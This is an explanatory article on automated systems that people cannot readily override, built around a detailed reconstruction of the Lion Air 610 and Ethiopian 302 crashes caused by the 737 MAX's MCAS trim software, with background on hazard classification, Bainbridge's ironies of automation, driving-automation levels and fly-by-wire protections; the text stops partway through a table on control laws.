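# When automated systems fail and people cannot override them: aircraft controls, self-driving cars and camera-issued tickets

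## What automation, authority and override mean

In 2018 and 2019, software trimmed two Boeing 737 MAX airliners nose-down, which means it moved the horizontal tail so that the nose tended to drop. Cars under computer control have crossed into oncoming traffic, and authorities have sent camera-issued fines to people who had done nothing wrong. These are all failures of automation, which is the use of a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do, without a person approving each step. When the machine goes wrong, someone has to notice and stop it before it does harm.

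Aircraft controls, self-driving cars and ticket cameras use very different equipment, but they all repeat the same four steps: measure, interpret, decide and act. An aircraft's sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, a self-driving car's sensors measure the positions of nearby vehicles, and a roadside radar measures the speed of a passing car. Software then uses the measurements to determine, for instance, whether the wing is close to stalling (losing lift because it meets the air too steeply), the lane is clear or the car is over the speed limit. A rule that engineers wrote or a program learned from examples sets the response. The system then moves the aircraft's tail, turns the car's wheels or prints a notice.

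In an aircraft or a car, this loop repeats continually, and each new measurement includes the effect of the last action. A traffic camera's later measurements cannot show that a notice already posted was wrong. That information can come only from a complaint by the recipient.

Safety engineers call the returning information feedback. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, gives an example of missing feedback. Pilots broke the brake pedals in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft, although no component of the simulator had been defective beforehand. A real aircraft pitches slightly nose-down as it stops. The simulator's software left that movement out, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to.

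The loop can fail at any step. A broken sensor can give a wrong measurement, or the system can misinterpret what it measures, for example by mistaking a shadow for a lane marking. The decision rule may be wrong, or someone may have entered the wrong settings in a system that otherwise works. Many wrong tickets come from settings or timing rather than image recognition. The camera reads the number plate correctly, but the software then checks the car against a speed limit or timetable that does not apply.

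### Fault, failure and hazard

In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out a vocabulary for system failures in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces inside the system. A failure occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service.

If a technician sets a speed camera's limit to 30 on a road where the limit is 50, the wrong setting is a fault. It stays dormant while cars pass at 25. When a car passes at 45, the camera records an offence that never took place, and this false record is an error. The failure is the notice that reaches the driver. If a clerk catches the record first, there is no failure, and many errors are contained within the system in this way. Avižienis and colleagues also recognise that a service can meet its specification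 exactly and still fail, because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. If the technician had copied the 30 from an official work order, the camera would have met its specification, but the driver would still have been fined.

Aviation uses the words a little differently. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines a failure as an occurrence that leaves a part no longer functioning as intended, and reserves "error" for mistakes by crews, mechanics and developers. It also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two sensors that ice over in the same cloud may therefore count as one failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A single point of failure is a component whose fault alone can cause the harmful outcome.

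Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. A hazard can exist when no part has failed, as when two aircraft in perfect working order are closer together than the minimum separation. They define a loss as anything the people concerned find unacceptable to lose, which can include money as well as lives. An unjustified fine that is still open would therefore be a hazard, and it would become a loss when the recipient pays it or misses the deadline.

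### Authority and override

Authority is how far, how fast and how often a system may act without a person's consent. A limit on one of these can be useless without limits on the others. For example, if software may move an aircraft's tail only one degree at a time, but as often as its rule applies, ten movements in the same direction add up to ten degrees. A ticket camera whose records an officer must approve formally has less authority than one that sends notices directly, but in practice it may not, because the officer may approve everything without reading it.

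A person overrides an automated system by stopping, reversing or replacing what it is doing. A pilot might cut the power to a motor, wind the tail back by hand, or switch off the autopilot and fly manually. Someone fined by a camera system overrides the fine by successfully challenging or appealing it. An override may have more to undo when the system has more authority.

### The four hazard classes

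Aircraft designers grade a failure condition by its effects, and this grade, called the hazard classification, determines how rare the condition must be. The FAA also has a category below the four classes, "no safety effect", for matters such as inconvenience to passengers.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft and its crew | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins; slightly more work, well within the crew's capabilities | Some physical discomfort |
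| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins; significantly more work or less efficient crew | Physical distress, possibly injuries |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins; distress or workload so great that nobody can rely on the crew to do their tasks accurately or completely | Serious or fatal injuries to a relatively small number |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths, which means two or more |

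A major failure condition may occur several times over the combined lives of a number of aircraft of one type. A hazardous one may occur a few times over the combined lives of all aircraft of that type, and a catastrophic one should not occur in that time. These categories also have numerical targets.

The classes depend on judgements about people as well as machines. An analyst who assumes that pilots will recognise a fault at once and counter it may put it in a milder class than an analyst who expects confusion, and a fault in a milder class is allowed to happen more often. So an optimistic view of the override can weaken the requirements on the machine. The US Congress addressed part of this problem in a 2020 law, and FAA guidance now emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them.

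### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Automated driving systems fall into two main groups: those that help a driver and those that replace one. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopts SAE's definitions in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which requires companies to report certain crashes.

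Level 1 helps with either steering or speed. Level 2 driver assistance can control both at once, but the driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart for the public, states that people are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Level 2 systems are already on millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

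At Level 4, driverless operation, the system does all the driving within set conditions, such as one part of a city, and anybody inside is a passenger. At Level 5, it does so without those limits. Level 3 is awkward because the system drives, but a person must be ready to take back control whenever the system prompts them.

The levels also differ in what happens after a breakdown. According to the international edition of the standard, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a Level 3 car may stop in its lane if its user should take over but does not. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, even after a complete loss of power. A minimal risk condition is the safest state the vehicle can reach, such as a stop off the traffic lane.

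In the standard, a level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car may operate at different levels on one journey. The level describes the role that the designers intend for the person. SAE International explains that drivers who stop watching the road still have the role of driver, even while they neglect it. This is a sensible way to define the levels, but it does not ensure that people will keep watching.

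### Bainbridge's argument

Doubts about that are older than automated cars. The classic statement is Bainbridge (1983), *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about control rooms in process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, began with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

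The first difficulty is keeping watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, even an attentive operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

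Taking over is also hard because manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may handle the controls like a beginner. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone responding to an alarm has had no such preparation. Yet when an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

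She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She held that a failure that unfolds within a few seconds and without warning requires a reliable automatic response. In her view, if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

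The paper bases its argument on existing studies and plant experience. Its half-hour figure does not apply directly to a driver, who has a moving road to look at, and its reasoning has lasted better than any single number in it. A review with the same main title, *Ironies of Automation* (2017), still proposed research on the issues the original paper raised. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures, which often treat human variability as a defect although they depend on it to work.

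### Four conditions for a usable override

Bainbridge's argument suggests a test for whether an override is usable: the person must notice that something is wrong, understand what is wrong, have a control that works, and have time to use it before the harm occurs. This is a working test for comparing aircraft, cars and fines, and does not come from any regulation.

A pilot can notice trouble from instruments, warnings or the feel of the controls. A driver may have only the view of the road, because a car that has misjudged its lane may give no alarm. A person fined by a camera system can't notice a problem until the letter arrives, so they won't know about it if the notice goes to an old address.

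People also need to understand whether and how the system has failed. With several alarms sounding, a pilot has to work out which system is moving the aircraft. A driver has to judge whether the car is about to correct a drift. Someone who has been fined needs the place, the time, the speed limit and the photograph, because they can't discover that the limit was wrong if they are told only that the car was speeding.

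A manual control has to work in the conditions of the emergency, and a successful demonstration on a calm day is little evidence that it will. The pilot's wheel has to be able to move the tail at the speed the aircraft has reached, and the driver's steering and braking have to override the computer's commands. Similarly, an appeal against a camera-issued ticket has to reach someone who looks at the evidence and has the power to cancel the fine.

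The time a pilot has to act depends on the aircraft's remaining height, and the time a driver has depends on the distance to the oncoming car. A person with a fine has until the deadline for payment or appeal. Noticing and understanding the problem takes up some of the time needed to act, so an early but obscure warning may be no more useful than a clear one that comes late.

### When nobody stops the machine

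People can fail to stop an automated system for three different reasons. There may be no override, as for a passenger in a driverless car that has no steering wheel or stop button. There may be an override that the person cannot use in time, as when a driver sees the danger half a second before impact. Or the person may use it in time without effect, as when a pilot turns the wheel and the tail does not move, or when someone appeals a fine and the appeal office sends a standard letter and lets the fine stand.

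Hazard analysis makes some of the same distinctions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) lists ways in which a control action can be unsafe: not providing it causes a hazard, providing it causes a hazard, it comes too early, too late or out of order, or it stops too soon. An override is itself a control action, so the list applies to people as well. A driver who corrects the steering and lets go while the car is still drifting has stopped too soon. But "not providing it" covers both a pilot who had no switch and a pilot who had one and did not realise it was needed, and those two problems need different fixes. Leveson and Thomas deal separately with safe control actions that the system does not carry out properly.

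NHTSA counts an automated system as engaged in a crash if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is therefore not classified as manual just because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment, but the count alone does not show whether the driver had a realistic chance to intervene.

If no override exists, designers have to add one or make the machine safe without it. If people override the system too late, they need an earlier warning, or the system needs less authority so that harm builds up more slowly. If the control does not work, someone has to repair it or, for a fine, repair the appeal procedure, and more attentive people will not help. An accident can involve more than one of these problems, since a control that would have worked early on may no longer work by the time the crew understands what is wrong.

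## Why two 737 MAX crews could not stop the trim software

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and on both flights a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Software responded by repeatedly moving the tail to push the nose down. The pilots had several ways to counter the software. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

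### What MCAS was for and how it worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than the previous generation of 737, in redesigned housings. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found early in the design that these engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Certification rules govern how hard a pilot must pull on the control column as a manoeuvre tightens. MCAS adjusted the tail slightly to push the nose down in such manoeuvres, so that the pilot still had to pull as hard as the rules required.

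KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, explains that Boeing also used MCAS because it made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training. Pilots did not learn that MCAS existed from either the flight manual or their training.

A 737's tail has two parts that raise and lower the nose. The elevators are hinged surfaces at the back, which move when a pilot pushes or pulls the column. The horizontal stabilizer is the much larger surface in front of them, and an electric motor tilts it to trim the aircraft, so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling. MCAS used the stabilizer. In its original form it worked like this:

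1. The pilots were flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the flaps (the wing surfaces that extend for slow flight) fully retracted.
2. One of two flight control computers was in charge, and it took the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side of the aircraft. If the angle exceeded a threshold that varied with speed, MCAS started.
3. MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle and the speed.
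4. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS returned the stabilizer to where it had been.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped at once. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS began a new nose-down movement.

With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the fourth step never happened. The fifth step was designed on the assumption that pilots would use the switches to return the aircraft fully to neutral trim each time. MCAS therefore started over whenever pilots released the switches, however far the stabilizer already was from neutral.

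The aircraft had a second sensor on the other side of the nose, but MCAS did not compare the two, so a fault in the one it was using could make the system fail.

Boeing also had to bypass an older protection. On other 737s, pulling the column back stops the motor from trimming nose-down, so a pilot who instinctively pulls against an unwanted movement also stops it. MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this protection whenever MCAS was active. Pulling still raised the nose through the elevators, but it did not stop the stabilizer from moving.

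### How partly countered movements add up

The first version of MCAS worked only at fairly high speeds and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where slower air pushes less on the tail and the stabilizer has to move further for the same effect. The limit rose to about 2.5 degrees. The flight recorder of Lion Air 610 shows that the first activation lasted about 10 seconds and moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8. One unit on the cockpit scale is one degree, and zero is full nose-down. The crew had set 6.6 units for take-off, so three full activations would have moved the trim to zero if the pilots had only touched the trim switches briefly after each one.

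The pilots' switches also moved the trim more slowly than MCAS did, because with the flaps up they ran it at the low rate while MCAS used the high one. At one point on Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the trim from 6.19 units to 4.67 in 6 seconds. The captain needed 8 seconds on the switches to bring it back to 6.27. A pilot who pressed for only as long as MCAS had run would leave the trim a little further nose-down each time.

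A simple sum, with invented but realistic numbers, shows how quickly this can go wrong. Suppose the trim starts at 5.5 units, each activation takes off 2.5, and the pilot puts back 1.5. The first activation lowers the trim to 3.0 and the pilot restores it to 4.5. The second lowers it to 2.0, and the pilot gets it back to 3.5. The third takes it to 1.0, and the pilot reaches 2.5. The fourth takes it to zero. The net loss per cycle is

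2.5 − 1.5 = 1 unit,

although the pilot has responded every time. If MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.25 units a second and the pilot at 0.2, each full cycle takes 10 + 7.5 + 5 = 22.5 seconds, counting the five-second pause. The fourth activation ends less than 80 seconds after the first began.

With the earlier limit of 0.6 degrees, the same pilot would have trimmed back more than enough to cancel every activation. Limiting each activation protected the aircraft only if the limit was smaller than the correction a busy pilot would make, and nothing limited the total movement. Boeing later changed the software so that it compares both sensors, activates once and leaves pilots able to override it with the control column.

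### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018, engineers at Denpasar in Indonesia replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor after several flights with faulty speed and altitude displays on the captain's side. The new sensor was misaligned and read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft then left for Jakarta with passengers on board.

The stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at lift-off and continued until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain's airspeed display disagreed with the first officer's. The captain handed over control, checked both displays against a standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong. While he was reaching for the checklists, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told him that the aircraft was diving.

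After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain saw that the stabilizer was moving without input from either pilot and treated this as a runaway stabilizer, a fault with a memorised procedure. He used the cutout switches on the centre console to disconnect the trim motor. A few minutes later he reconnected it, and the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he cut the power again. For the rest of the flight the crew trimmed by hand, using the wheels on either side of the console.

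So a crew that had never heard of MCAS could use the override, but this crew had some help. The captain knew that engineers had just replaced the sensor, and Indonesian investigators thought this may have helped, according to FlightGlobal. He gave the controls to the pilot with the working display, and a third pilot was free to watch the flight path. Even so, MCAS activated several times before the crew worked out what was happening.

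Their decision to fly on to Jakarta is harder to defend, and the investigators called it "highly unusual". Boeing had records of 30 flights, across all its models, in which the stick shaker activated between 2001 and 2018. Only five, including this one, continued to their destinations. The captain reasoned that none of the three checklists he had completed required him to land at the nearest suitable airport.

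After landing, the captain recorded the speed and altitude disagreements and a warning light in the maintenance log, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. He also filed an online safety report, which described the speed trim system as "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, roughly two hours after the aircraft crashed.

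### Lion Air 610

The next crew took off with the same misaligned sensor. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The captain flew while the first officer spoke to air traffic control and looked for the right checklist.

MCAS first activated about two minutes after take-off, when the flaps were fully up. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose back up. This worked, though probably by accident, because MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended. The flaps stayed out for almost two minutes, which gave the crew a chance to recover. Then the flaps came in again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed. The NTSB counts more than 20 further activations in the next six minutes.

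The captain countered 21 activations of the trim software, each time bringing the trim back to between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which he had taken more than a minute to find. He was also answering the controllers, who gave the flight a series of new headings. The captain sent for an engineer who was travelling as a passenger and asked someone to look at what had happened. Neither pilot ever identified a runaway stabilizer or touched the cutout switches.

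A little over a minute before the crash, the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention that he had been trimming nose-up every few seconds. KNKT could not establish why. The captain may not have realised how much he was trimming, may have been too busy to say so, or may have expected the first officer to find out from the feel of the controls. Lion Air's procedures did not require a pilot to describe the handling when giving up control.

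The recorder shows what followed.

| Seconds after the first officer took control | Stabilizer input | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | MCAS nose-down for 8 seconds | 3.4, from 5.4 | – |
| 14 | First officer nose-up for 1 second | 3.5 | – |
| 21 | MCAS nose-down for 3 seconds, then first officer nose-up for 1 | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 25 | First officer nose-up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | – |
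| 33 | MCAS nose-down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 42 | First officer nose-up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | – |
| 49 | MCAS nose-down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 52 | First officer nose-up for 2 seconds | – | – |

In this last minute, MCAS ran for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed against it for 10. He said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was asking the controller to keep other traffic clear, answered that it was OK. When the first officer made his last trim input, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended 8 seconds later.

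The column forces in the table arise because the pilot has to deflect the elevators further to hold the nose up as the stabilizer tilts nose-down, and a device that imitates air pressure makes the column heavier as speed increases. The false sensor reading probably added to the force, because another function alters the column force at high angles of attack, and that function's warning light came on. Certification rules allow a pull of up to 125 lb for a recovery from an out-of-trim dive, so 93 lb is within the rules. But with the stabilizer almost at its nose-down limit, that pull was no longer enough to keep the aircraft level.

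Fortune (2018) quoted Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator and airline pilot, asking why one crew coped with the fault and the next did not. The crews fared differently largely because of how they divided the work. On the earlier flight, the pilot struggling with the column said so, and a colleague with attention to spare looked for the cause. On Lion Air 610, the captain cancelled each activation so effectively that the first officer had little sign of how serious the problem was until he took over the controls.

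### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the MAX's flight manual. The new text described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading, and the FAA instructed pilots to move the stabilizer cutout switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to pass on written instructions but did not require formal training.

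On flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped shortly after lift-off to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude displays diverged. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 9 seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement. Five seconds after he released the trim switches, MCAS acted again. He reversed all of the second movement, but not the rest of the first.

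The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them. The same response had saved the earlier Lion Air flight, and it worked as intended here. The recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands but only three stabilizer movements, which fits one command arriving while the motor had no power.

Cutting the power stopped the stabilizer where it was. The aircraft was still out of trim, so the crew had to keep pulling to stay level. The same switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they could move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel. The crew reported that manual trim was not working.

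A manual trim wheel can become very hard to turn in these conditions. When a pilot pulls back on the column, the raised elevators press down on the rear of the tail, and this load resists moving the stabilizer back towards nose-up. The load grows roughly with the square of airspeed, so it is about twice as large at 350 knots as at 250. Relaxing the pull on the column makes the wheel easier to turn, but it also lets the nose drop, and an aircraft soon after take-off has little height to lose.

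About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder picked up two brief nose-up inputs from the electric switches, so the motor probably had power again. The crew were most likely trying to trim the aircraft with the motor because they could not do it by hand. The inputs were too short to restore the trim. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again, and the aircraft pitched into its final dive.

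Restoring power went against the new instructions, but leaving it off would have meant holding a heavy column indefinitely, with a trim wheel the crew could not turn. The safe sequence was to trim fully with the electric switches first and then cut the power. The sequence was simple, but in flight the crew had to work out that cutting the power would stop the fault and also disable their best means of correcting its effects.

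### What the safety assessment assumed

During development, Boeing considered an unwanted MCAS activation and classified it as "major", two grades below catastrophic. FAA guidance does not accept a design in which one fault can cause a catastrophic outcome, but the requirement for a "major" hazard is much weaker, and a system that relies on a single sensor can meet it.

The classification depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. The NTSB lists four that Boeing used, all consistent with FAA guidance. Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with ordinary use of the controls, without a special procedure. Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength. They would immediately re-trim to remove any heavy force on the column, and they would follow the memorised procedure for the fault. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly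 trim out MCAS* describes the expected sequence, in which pilots would pull on the column and then trim until the force had gone.

Each assumption seems reasonable for a fault that occurs alone, which is how Boeing tested it. In the simulator, engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, and pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose go down. The tests did not include a failed angle-of-attack sensor, so the pilots did not experience the stick shaker or the speed and altitude warnings that such a failure would produce. Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to test the response to unwanted MCAS movement regardless of its cause. But the cause affects what pilots see and hear, and therefore what they think has gone wrong.

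After Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

Boeing had a warning about response time in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The guidance assumed a response in about four seconds. The test result appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff. At the speed recorded on Lion Air 610, MCAS would move the stabilizer by about one unit in four seconds and complete a full activation in ten. One pilot's time is little evidence of how the average pilot would respond, but it does count against an assessment that relied on practically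 every crew responding promptly, particularly since Boeing increased the authority of MCAS after the test.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several alerts at once. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking how pilots respond. It also asked for cockpit systems that show crews which action to take first. The House committee's staff noted that Boeing and the FAA, which had delegated part of the certification work to Boeing, both still suggested that the aircraft had complied with the rules. The staff took this as evidence that the rules themselves were inadequate.

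### The dispute over crews and maintenance

Some of the criticism of the crews and the airline is well founded. Molloy (2019) notes in *Lion Air Flight 610* that the report by KNKT, the Indonesian accident investigator, listed nine contributing factors. It treated Boeing as the start of a chain of events that ended in disaster only because the other factors were also present. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. It also found that the two Lion Air pilots had each become absorbed in a separate task and had not coordinated. The first officer did not carry out the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed when the captain asked for them, and the captain did not check. BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, reproduces the report's finding that weaknesses in the crew's handling and communication had already appeared in training.

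The engineer at Denpasar did not write down the values from the sensor's installation test, although the procedures required it. The photographs he gave investigators as evidence of a good result showed a different aircraft. Boeing and the NTSB later installed a sensor with a deliberate 33-degree error, and the same test method detected the error. KNKT concluded that a properly performed test should have caught the original sensor's 21-degree error, but could not determine whether the test at Denpasar had been successful.

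Boeing had also left the engineers and pilots without a useful clue. The MAX was supposed to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message whenever the two sensors differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020. The checklist for the message did not instruct crews to stop the trim or do anything else, but the message would have pointed to the sensor, and the previous night's captain could have reported it. KNKT found that only the maintenance task for that message would have fixed the fault.

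The investigators disagreed more openly about flight 302. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) published its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, in 2022. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the report's probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of a false angle-of-attack reading. According to Key.Aero, both the NTSB and the BEA, France's accident investigators, questioned the findings and proposed changes. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its comments on its own website because the EAIB had left them out of the final report.

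The NTSB did not dispute that MCAS had pushed the nose down. It objected, Aviation Week reports, that the crew could still have recovered the aircraft by following the procedures of the time. This is compatible with its criticism of Boeing in 2019, because a procedure can save an aircraft even if many crews would fail to carry it out under pressure.

The earlier Lion Air flight shows that recovery was possible, and the recording from flight 610 shows a captain keeping control for minutes with the trim switches alone. But three crews faced the fault and responded in three different ways, none of them as Boeing had assumed, and only one crew landed. Three flights are too few to calculate a success rate, but they show that Boeing should not have relied on a prompt and correct response as the main protection against one bad sensor. The crews' mistakes help explain the accidents, but they do not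 make the original design any safer.

### How the override fared on the four conditions

The pilots could see the trim wheels turn whenever the stabilizer moved, and could feel the column grow heavy. But a turning wheel was not unusual, because another function, the speed trim system, routinely moves the stabilizer during take-off and climb. The captain of the earlier flight still attributed the movement to speed trim after landing, writing in his safety report that the system had been running in the wrong direction. On flight 610, the noise and vibration of the stick shaker competed with every other sign for the pilots' attention.

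The fault was hard to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS stopped whenever a pilot trimmed against it and started again after a pause, so each intervention could appear to have worked. The most prominent warnings concerned airspeed, and flight 610's crew followed the airspeed checklist. The Ethiopian crew had been told about this type of fault and used the cutout switches after two activations, so the written instructions appear to have helped with diagnosis.

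The aircraft had four controls that might have worked, but each had a limitation. Pulling the column raised the nose but no longer stopped the trim motor. The electric trim switches stopped MCAS for five seconds at a time. The cutout switches stopped it for good, but they also left the stabilizer stuck where it was. The hand wheel could then move the stabilizer if the air loads were low enough for a person to turn it. The first Lion Air crew used these controls in a combination that worked, while the Ethiopian crew cut the power too early, with the aircraft still out of trim.

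The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had enough time to use the cutout switches, since the captain kept control of the aircraft for more than five minutes after MCAS resumed. They did not use the switches because they had not identified the fault. After the captain handed over control, the first officer had about a minute, and the trim got worse for most of it. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the crew used the switches and stopped the software, but they could not reverse the nose-down trim it had already applied.

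## Flight computers that stand between the pilot and the controls

On the 737 MAX, software moved one part of the tail while the pilots kept a mechanical connection to the rest. On many other airliners, most of the controls have no such connection. In this arrangement, called fly-by-wire, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far each surface on the wings and tail should move, so the pilot does not set those movements directly.

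The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes one such system, on the Airbus A330, in *In-flight upset* (2011), its final report on a Qantas accident. The computers send commands to hydraulic actuators, which move the control surfaces. Sensors report each surface's position, and the computers correct any difference from the commanded position. The system steadies the aircraft, reduces the crew's work and makes envelope protection possible. Envelope protection is software that keeps the aircraft within set limits of angle, speed or load, sometimes against the pilot's input.

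A pilot's request can also fail at the last step, when the computers are working but the actuators have no hydraulic pressure. Preliminary findings suggest that this happened to an Air India A320neo on 4 August 2026, when a loss of hydraulics meant the pilot's input had no effect for about four seconds. In the Qantas accident, by contrast, the tail moved exactly as the computers had wrongly commanded.

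Airbus's stall protection changes what the stick does. BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's accident investigators, explains how this works on the A321. Once the measured angle of attack reaches a threshold, the stick's position sets the angle of attack. If the pilot lets go, the computers return the aircraft to the threshold. If the pilot pulls all the way back, they allow a slightly larger angle, which the pilot cannot exceed. Both angles decrease as the aircraft flies faster.

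### Limits a pilot can and cannot exceed

Airbus uses these hard limits for its main protections. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, have soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall or banks too steeply, but a pilot who pulls or turns hard enough can exceed the limit.

A hard limit is useful when there is no time for careful flying. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. The limit can also protect a crew that has missed something. In July 2012 an Air France A321 slowed on its approach to Paris without the pilots noticing, and the angle-of-attack protection activated. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records no injuries or damage.

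The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot may prefer to overstress the aircraft if the alternative is a collision. The measurements may also be wrong. A pilot with a hard limit may then be unable to stop the computers from lowering the nose, even when the pilot knows the aircraft is in no danger of stalling.

A soft limit helps only if the pilot recognises the false command and has the strength and time to oppose it. The experience of the MAX crews shows that pilots may not be able to do this. Boeing's approach can also let bad data into the system. The ATSB describes a Boeing 777 that pitched up without a command near Perth in 2005, after two motion sensors had failed inside its single reference unit. A software flaw let the unit treat readings from one of the failed sensors as valid.

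Incident reports are a poor way to decide between the two designs, because a false activation that injures people leads to a long investigation, while there may be little record of the times a limit prevented a stall.

### Spare computers, sensor voting and simpler control laws

A fly-by-wire aircraft depends on its computers, so it carries several. The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. One primary computer acts as master, and the others can take over if it develops a fault. Each computer has two channels with separate processors and power supplies. One channel calculates a command and the other checks it. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels to make it less likely that both contain the same coding mistake. But both teams worked from the same specification, so a mistake in it could appear in both channels.

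The computers also compare sensors. When three sensors measure the same quantity, a common method is to take the median, or middle value. If the readings are 2, 3 and 50 degrees, the median is 3 and the false 50 has no effect, whereas the average would be more than 18. Engineers call this kind of comparison voting. It works well when one sensor is bad, but two sensors that are wrong in the same way can outvote a correct third.

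When too much has failed for the protections to be reliable, the computers switch to a simpler set of rules, called a control law. The A330 has three levels of control law.

| Control law | When it applies | Protection |
|---|---|---|
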